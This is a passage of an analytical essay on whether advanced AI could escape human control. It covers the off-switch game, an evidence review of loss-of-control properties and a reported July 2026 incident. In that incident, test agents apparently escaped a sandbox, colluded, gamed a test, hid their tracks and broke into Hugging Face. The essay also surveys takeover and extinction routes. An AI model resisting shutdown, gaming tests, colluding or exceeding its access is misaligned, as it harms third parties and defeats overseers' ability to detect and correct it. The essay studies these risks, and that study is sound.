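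People make mistakes, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple formula for that case. If the person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8 to the robot, still more than the 4 it gets by bypassing her. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.2, and the robot does better to bypass her. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are more confident that the action is good.

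| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer human mistakes it will tolerate. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only to someone who is right at least 98% of the time, and one that is completely sure will bypass anyone who might ever be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes, in a more general setting, that when people are not fully rational, a machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

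Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. A sensible adult may also choose badly when the robot has seen something she has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds this possibility to the game.

Everything in the table depends on what the robot believes, whether or not the belief is true. A robot that is 99% sure behaves the same way whether it is right or wrong, so the protection fails when people need it most. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because they would have to trade usefulness for the extra safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can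 choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" notes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could learn the human's wishes in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn them, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes a robot that aims at the human's good, and doesn't show how to build one.

The game complicates both sides of the dispute between Russell and LeCun. Russell had told a journalist that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, yet the machine in his own game has a goal that gives it reason to accept shutdown. So LeCun is right that resistance to shutdown depends on design. But the machine in the game is safe because it has a particular kind of uncertainty about its objective. Engineers would have to build in that uncertainty, and much AI research has assumed that the objective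 is fixed and known.

### Whether anyone would be so stupid

LeCun thought that instrumental convergence would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared this to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would leave out the brakes. He also gave reasons why a badly designed machine would not be a catastrophe. A robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to stay on after delivering it. Engineers can add terms to a machine's objective when it behaves badly. Even a superintelligent machine can be physically attacked, just as a virus can kill a person. And a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

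The point about the coffee holds only for jobs that end, and running a power grid doesn't. Adding new terms later is a good idea, but a machine pursuing its old objective would do worse by that objective if people changed it, so it would have the same reason to resist correction as to resist shutdown. Bengio took Russell's objection to guard machines to be that they would carry weapons and might have misaligned goals themselves. LeCun answered that the guards would be like a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems. That describes what the guards should do without explaining how their designers would make sure they did it.

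LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, offered the company as an example of people correcting a bad objective. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clicks several years before and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. I think the example counts against LeCun's claim that only stupid people would make this mistake, because Facebook's engineers were not stupid. It supports his claim that people notice and repair such mistakes, although a news feed does nothing to stop its owners from changing it.

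Bengio suspected that the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people would solve the problem, while Russell was not. If so, more facts about robots would not settle that part of the disagreement. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* mostly agrees with Russell and Bengio, but says that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and warns that the exchange may disorient a newcomer.

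### Whether trained systems have goals at all

Both men were arguing about machines whose objective somebody writes down. Developers shape today's language models largely by training, and a model may learn something other than what they intended, as did the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot. In one experiment, Betley and others trained models on a narrow task, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated ways. This weakens the premise that designers choose a machine's goals, because the researchers chose the training task but did not predict the behaviour it produced.

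A sceptic can use the same fact against Russell. If training produces a jumble of habits rather than a goal, the machine may have no reason to preserve itself. LeCun made a similar point about drives in 2019, when he called instrumental subgoals much weaker than hardwired objectives. Christopher Summerfield and others have since compared research on scheming AI to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They warn that without proper controls, researchers risk reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

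This is the best of the sceptics' replies, because it challenges an assumption behind both Russell's model and the off-switch game. A system without stable goals is unlikely to carry out a ten-year plan to take over, but it is also hard to predict, and its designers can't claim to have chosen its goals. It could still do damage by pursuing a goal only for as long as a task lasts.

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* raises a related philosophical objection, that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass us is about general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is about skill at attaining given ends, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A concerned expert could repair the argument by speaking only of skill at attaining ends, but would then have to show that this skill alone is enough to defeat human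 opposition, which is harder to establish than the original wording suggests.

### What experiments had shown by mid-2025

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic check on the evidence. It reviews 19 studies, each of which tested for one or more of eight properties that would help a system escape control, for a total of 25 assessments. Three of the researchers separately scored each assessment on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote.

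Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure, so a test for deception shouldn't merely pick up memorised text. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is how far its results hold outside the test. An assessment could score "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each. The evidence counted as speculative if any score was "insufficient", weak if most were "proceed with caution", and strong if most were "reasonable".

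| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that had looked right in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
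| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training rewards it | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Trying to avoid shutdown | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs for some advantage | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

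Uuk and colleagues summarise loss of control as "weakly plausible". They are grading the evidence, and they say explicitly that the grade doesn't mean the risk is unlikely. Sceptics will probably still quote it as a low probability, because it sounds like one. If engineers had tested a bridge only with toy lorries, they would have weak evidence that it could collapse, whether the real chance was 1% or 50%.

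The evidence on self-preservation bears most directly on whether AI can be switched off. Lynch and others put 16 leading models into invented crises in which they faced shutdown, and found that models acted to prevent it. But the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may have just been solving the problem they were given. Some reasoned about what was good for the organisation rather than for themselves. Greenblatt and others saw a model reason about protecting its existing preferences from retraining. This behaviour became much less common when they removed the explicit information that retraining threatened those preferences. Role-play could explain both results.

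These experiments refute the claim that a language model will never act against shutdown unless somebody programs it to, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. None of the 25 assessments earned a "reasonable" score for external validity. That may never change for the most dangerous cases, because no responsible researcher would let a model really try to escape. The one assessment that received the top overall grade was evidence against the danger, since models did badly on a careful test of situational awareness.

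The selection of studies probably favours alarming results, since the team looked for influential work and null results attract less attention. Three of the six researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which Pinker lists among the institutes devoted to existential threats. Any bias from either source should have made the evidence look stronger, yet the verdict was still only "weakly plausible". However, the scoring is subjective. Stricter scoring would lower six of the eight properties to speculative, and more generous scoring would raise agency and strategic deception to highly plausible.

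The review covers only active loss of control and only models released up to mid-2025, which Uuk and colleagues describe as a generation behind the frontier. We therefore can't use it to judge how the models of 2026 behave. By the time it was published, there was also evidence from outside the laboratory.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on 26 August, the same day that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, which is not long for an incident of this size,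 and depended on OpenAI for access (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

They found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each supposed to work in its own sealed environment. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. ABC News reports that about 700 took part in the break-in itself and tried to hide their actions.

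A forensic analysis by Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The attackers also compromised login credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

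The instrumental convergence argument predicts this kind of behaviour. As far as the reports show, nobody gave the agents a drive to dominate or told them to attack a company. They had a test to pass, and they broke out, cooperated and hid evidence in the course of passing it. Summerfield's warning still applies to their motives, since agents that have learned from human writing about hacking might imitate hackers without anything like a plan. But it made little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents had real goals or only behaved as if they did.

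The attack also exposes a gap in the claim that people can stop a misbehaving machine. OpenAI presumably could have shut its agents down at any time that week, but it didn't know that it needed to. An off switch works only if someone notices the problem, traces it to the right machine and decides to act, and a system that hides what it has done makes the problem harder to notice.

Pinker's confidence that engineers test AI before they use it also looks weaker, because these agents caused damage during a test. In 2018 he could write that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". The agents of 2026 got out of the lab, although they did not take it over.

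None of this was a full loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, it was probably a deviation, since nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. The agents were trying to beat a test, so their behavior isn't direct evidence that a system would fight to stay switched on. It is much better evidence that AI systems will act together against their overseers' wishes than that nobody could stop them.

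ABC News mentions further autonomous attacks that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. The models in those cases didn't have to break out, because the companies had already given them internet access, deliberately or by mistake. In all of the incidents, including OpenAI's, developers had intentionally removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. A sceptic can fairly say that we therefore learn little from them about products with the safeguards in place. But LeCun asked who would build a car without brakes, and here competent companies removed the safeguards for what seemed to them a good reason. In OpenAI's case, the closed environment meant to make this safe failed.

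In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get. "Major warning shot" is a fair description, but the investigation did not test the forecast that it might be the last.

### What sceptics said afterwards

The attack did not change the minds of the best-known sceptics. In October, LeCun still called an AI takeover science fiction. He also told Forlini that the year's incidents were "totally preventable". That is consistent with what he wrote in 2019, since he always accepted that there would be mistakes and compared them to early jetliners losing their wings. His remark addresses whether better engineering could have prevented the attack, but it doesn't explain why agents without any survival instinct behaved as they did. His original argument gave no reason to expect that behaviour.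 TVW, a broadcaster in Washington state, also quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", but gives no date, so he may not have been responding to the attack.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists have hardly asked where its claims come from. He thinks the real counter-argument is about this framing, not probabilities. He may well be right about the journalists. But his objection applies to extinction predictions made by people in the industry, and Hugging Face's analysis of an attack on its own systems is a different kind of evidence.

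Das came closest to addressing the mechanism. Speaking to ABC News in September, after the reports had appeared, he said he saw no plausible path for a model to improve itself in a way "that would escape humanity's control". In the same article, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology warned of a different danger, that vague instructions might next time send a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. Like the agents in July, such a swarm would not need to improve itself, and it could do terrible harm without ending human control of AI. Das was denying the larger claim, and his reason was the shortage of computing power and good data, which had little to do with off switches.

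## The argument that advanced AI is far off or that the world would hold it back

Das doubts how capable AI will become, so he could be right even if machines had every reason to resist their overseers. Other sceptics accept that very capable machines may be built, but expect laboratories, supply chains, laws and slow-moving organisations to limit what those machines can do. A long wait would give people time to prepare, whereas strong obstacles would protect them even if they did not prepare.

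### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Developers train these models mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, and LeCun argues that text contains only a small part of what people know. A baby, for example, learns that objects fall by dropping them, years before it can read about gravity. LeCun thinks a system that has only read about the world can't foresee the results of its actions well enough to plan, and he wants to build systems with an internal "world model" instead.

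In lectures since 2023 he has also given a mathematical reason. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer permanently off course, then an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never undo one. Programmers often make mistakes and still produce working software, because they run the program, see it fail and fix it. One natural way to test whether language models can do the same is to measure the length of the tasks they can finish.

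Many researchers share LeCun's doubt about the method, including 76% of those in the AAAI survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite. But the survey question was about "scaling up current approaches", and developers no longer rely only on scale. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. A respondent could doubt that bigger models will be enough and still expect these additions to work. The question also didn't cover how soon somebody might find a better approach, or whether a system could escape human control without being AGI.

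### What the measurements of 2026 show

Three tests help show whether current methods are reaching their limits. METR estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software. The January values below come from its *Time Horizon 1.1* and the latest from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The foundation published the newest score in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports the results on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

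| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023; 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025 | At least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 0.5% for the best system at the test's release in March 2026 | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% for the best system at its launch in July 2025 | 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra |

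The rise in METR's time horizon is hard to reconcile with LeCun's mathematical argument. If errors were impossible to undo, a horizon more than 250 times as long would require an error rate more than 250 times lower. Either models now make far fewer fatal mistakes or they recover from many of them, and in both cases errors limit them much less than they did three years ago. ARC-AGI-3 is awkward for sceptics who instead think that language models only repeat patterns from their training, because its designers meant the games to be new to the models.

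Each measure has serious limits. A model that succeeds at a task half the time isn't reliable at it. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could *reliably* complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, while METR's January table gave the best model a 50% horizon of more than five hours. METR also says that its tasks can't give dependable readings above 16 hours, so we can't tell from this test how much further the newest models have gone.

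The ARC-AGI-3 score depends heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with memory-management features designed by OpenAI, and the ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that this made it AGI. The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and issued a corrected set in June. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians had not yet verified it, but they can check a proof by reading it, which nobody can do with a plan for running a government.

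This evidence does not refute LeCun's point about robots. None of the three tests requires a system to handle physical objects, so a perfect score on each would not show that a machine can do what a ten-year-old does in a kitchen. Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. Their examples of weakness include counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. But jaggedness also makes such failures less reassuring than sceptics take them to be, because a system may not need the skills it lacks to do harm, just as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to handle physical objects.

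### When "far off" is a reason to wait

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. The report defined AGI as AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus put the "first general AI system" at October 2032. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI, so the dates do not all conflict.

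Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up AI research. According to Wiblin, Christiano expects this to bring much faster gains within a year or two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work has gone from people copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot in 2023 to agents writing whole files. But *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the website Interconnects, predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because each additional agent or unit of computing power brings more repetition and waste. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly plateau, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

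Even if a sceptic is right about when dangerous AI will most likely arrive, the case for waiting also depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2050, but the expert sees a 10% chance of arrival by 2032 and a 25% chance by 2038. Suppose also that preparation takes six years, because people must test safeguards, train inspectors and negotiate treaties. A government that starts in 2026 finishes in 2032 and runs a 10% risk of being late. If it starts in 2032, it finishes in 2038 and the risk is 25%. By the expert's own estimates, waiting those six years adds 15 percentage points to the risk.

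This result depends on preparation taking six years. If it took six months, the government could safely wait much longer, provided that it could recognise the danger six months ahead. The claim that advanced AI is "far off" gives neither an arrival date nor the time needed to prepare. A forecast that gives only a best guess at the date omits the chance of an early arrival, which matters most.

There is still a respectable case for waiting, because early preparation may be designed for the wrong kind of system. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, compares us to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. This is a good reason to postpone safeguards that depend on the details of a future system, but not to postpone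 measures that would help with almost any system, such as finding out promptly what AI agents have done.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are the most influential defenders of the idea that the world will slow AI down. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and through the choices of people and institutions. They don't expect its capabilities to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they write that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against their view.

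Their argument divides progress into four stages, for which Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives examples:

1. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models.
2. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Individuals adopt the products and learn how to use them, for instance to create simple apps.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt, until software that fits each person's needs becomes ordinary.

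Better models speed up the first stage but do much less for the later ones, where the limits are things like training, legal liability and the difficulty of reorganising a firm. For example, in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

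AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals tried a more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, it missed two thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was using the doctors' diagnosis to predict the disease.

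From this they conclude that people can keep an AI system's power small however capable it becomes. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to replace the vague idea of "intelligence" with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world. Power depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design. A chess program that can beat every human has no power over people, because it is connected only to a chessboard. Similarly, people decide whether to give an AI system a bank account, a laboratory or command of a factory. The Carnegie Endowment, summarising a podcast with Kapoor, reports his view that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real-world power.

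The same reasoning leads them to discount recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. A system could redesign itself many times and still lack permission to run a hospital. Anthropic is more worried, writing that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control and would make how people secure and monitor AI more important. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

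The distinction between capability and power is also weaker than the chess example suggests. It holds for a system that people keep isolated, but an AI agent is useful because people connect it to other systems. A capable agent may then gain access that nobody granted, by finding a software flaw or by persuading someone who has that access. Capability can therefore turn into power, and how often it does depends on how good the surrounding defences are.

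### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed after the Hugging Face attack

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised their thesis as the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The July attack on Hugging Face tested this claim directly, because the agents attacked during an evaluation, before any customer had bought the model.

In their response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how unevenly AI would advance, and so how quickly it could become good at cyberattacks. They now sound more cautious about control. The guide had said that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly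 hard". A year later they wrote that known methods would have prevented the attack, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents is unsolved and will need urgent investment.

They believe that their "continuity hypothesis" has held up. The rogue behaviour came to light and caused a public outcry while agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from doing serious harm. If that pattern continues, society will get many small warnings before a large failure. This is the most reassuring conclusion anyone can draw from the attack, but we only know about agents whose tracks somebody found, so the known cases can't show that all agents hide badly.

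According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the same attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Christiano and the two Princeton researchers agree that people noticed this attack in time, but they disagree about whether there will be more incidents that people can survive and learn from before one that they can't survive.

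*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies, since something unprecedented could also begin slowly. The reasoning is valid, so slow adoption in 2024 can't settle what happens in 2034. But it doesn't show that AI *will* depart from the pattern of past technologies, and that pattern is still evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing a median outcome, which leaves room for worse ones, though they have not put a probability on those.

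### The physical obstacles to killing everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor's limits are mostly social. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, has studied the physical limits. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (*Scientific American*, 2025). His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They then tried to refute it by asking whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

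RAND researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Gulf News reports that RAND also judged an AI unable "at present" to cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command systems. RAND warned that this could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if it gained unauthorised access.

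Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The third route was to heat the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, which industry already knows how to produce, would make the Earth uninhabitable.

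The team could not rule out two routes to extinction, although each would be immensely difficult. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all, so the study is poor support for the claim that extinction is impossible. He rejects stopping AI development over this risk, because people would lose its benefits, but recommends work on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases and better disease surveillance.

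Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, puts more weight on the difficulty of making a virus. He told Scripps News in September 2026 that it is like building with Lego without instructions. The order of the steps and the temperature must be right, and one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse. He says inventing drugs would be easy if a good design were enough. He also points out that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons on the internet, yet few people make the weapons, because laws, police and controls on materials stop them.

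This is strong evidence that information alone does not give anyone a weapon, but weaker evidence that an AI able to supply the missing skill would not. We are protected today partly because few people have both the knowledge and the wish to use it. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies in the same article that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick one of them into making a virus. For that to happen, the scientist, her colleagues and her suppliers would all have to fail to notice. The experiment would also have to work, and Xing's point about temperature and sequence applies to a deceived scientist as much as to a willing one.

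Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes a similar barrier at nuclear sites, where operators keep the systems physically separate from the internet. She mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities after entering on a USB drive. Her example supports both sides, because the separation forced the attackers to find a physical way in but didn't stop them.

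### Obstacles to extinction and obstacles to takeover

Vermeer's team studied only human extinction, leaving out global catastrophes and the collapse of society. That was a sensible way to study extinction, but loss of control requires much less. The team listed four things an AI would need to kill everyone, and several of them would be easier to achieve or unnecessary if the AI only had to stop people from regaining control.

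| What an AI would need for extinction, according to RAND | What it would need for a loss of control |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Any objective that human oversight would get in the way of |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants | Enough influence over important systems to make stopping it very costly |
| The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing | Concealment or persuasion for long enough to become hard to remove |
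| The ability to continue without any human support | Continued human support, willing or unwilling |

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions the first requirement even for extinction. He told Scripps News that, like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, an AI whose goal was merely to run more computers might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. But his scenario depends on machines that can build factories and more machines on their own, and no such machines exist.

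Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) replies that an AI which had already taken control would not need to cause extinction quickly. It could order some people to make weapons and use them against others, and would have billions of years to reach the isolated survivors in Vermeer's pathogen scenario. The reply is convincing if control is permanently lost, because obstacles to a quick extinction then matter much less. But it assumes the AI has already won control, which is the hardest part. While people still have control, supply chains, locked doors and suspicious colleagues can all stop it.

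Concerned experts therefore need to explain how an AI could win control with little physical reach, and they usually point to fast action through computers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Gulf News explains that such attacks could reach power grids, water supplies and banks without using robots. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the point, writing that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out autonomously. Even if hospitals are slow to adopt AI, an agent could still break into their networks.

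Some experts told Gulf News that bots seizing the whole internet is far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. An AI that did damage quickly might also still not be able to stay in charge. Large AI models run on specialised chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and most hijacked home computers could not run them. People could cut the power, and a country that had lost its banks for a week would have a strong motive to do so. The speed of digital systems makes a limited loss of control easy to believe, but a permanent one would need something more, such as human allies or machines that can defend and maintain the hardware.

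Christiano tries to supply it. Wiblin lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as advantages he expects AI systems to have. He thinks a swarm of agents might be able to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Including persuasion strengthens the argument, because an AI that recruits people can have them do physical work without building robots. The date is much harder to defend, because manufacturing drones and robots in large numbers takes years. Scripps News notes that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling a humanoid robot.

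Passive loss of control, by contrast, requires no attack or robots, because it happens as institutions adopt AI and come to depend on it. As an example of how slowly institutions adopt new technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not replacing it. The same inertia would make an AI system hard to remove once an institution had reorganized around it. Slow adoption delays this dependence but does not prevent it, and *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades to systems that could replace people in much of what they do.

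How far along that path we are depends on what we count. Bengio and colleagues write that people have adopted AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures that access is not the same as use, and that how long people use AI and for what matters more. Theirs is the better measure of dependence, since a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has given up no authority over anything. A still better measure would be which decisions people can no longer make without AI, but neither set of figures shows that.

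A slow process also gives people chances to correct it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers. We depend completely on electricity, but nobody says that we have lost control to it. To show that AI is different, a concerned expert has to explain why people would go on delegating after they have seen the harm. The usual explanation is competition, because a firm or an army that takes decisions back from AI may lose to one that doesn't. That is plausible for trading and war, but much less so for courts or schools, which have no rival to overtake them.

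Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that the great changes would take decades and that people have a lot of collective say in how they turn out. He and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. But they present their view as advice as well as prediction, describing AI as a tool that we "can and should" remain in control of. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, similarly wrote in November that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams reports that he thought avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to change course.

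## Whether the expert is in a position to know

Nobody can yet check whether institutions will hold AI back, or whether people will keep a collective say in what it becomes. When listeners can't check a claim, they tend to judge the person who makes it. Long experience improves some kinds of judgement, but in others it only makes people more confident. So LeCun may not know whether AI systems could get out of hand, though it seems reasonable to suppose that he would after decades of building them.

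### When experience makes someone a good judge

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who judge well, and Kahneman much of his showing how often intuition fails, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

Klein's examples include nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. One of Kahneman's examples is his own work interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he had got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain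 about them.

The nurses could learn to recognize infections because certain signs reliably precede them, and because the nurses saw many sick babies and soon found out whether each suspicion was right. Kahneman and Klein conclude that skilled intuition requires both a regular environment and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is poor evidence of skill, since people feel equally sure whether or not these conditions hold.

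Feedback can also mislead. One doctor in the early twentieth century seemed unusually good at predicting which of his patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. An AI company that doesn't look for misbehaviour has a milder version of this problem, because every month without a known incident seems to confirm that its systems are safe.

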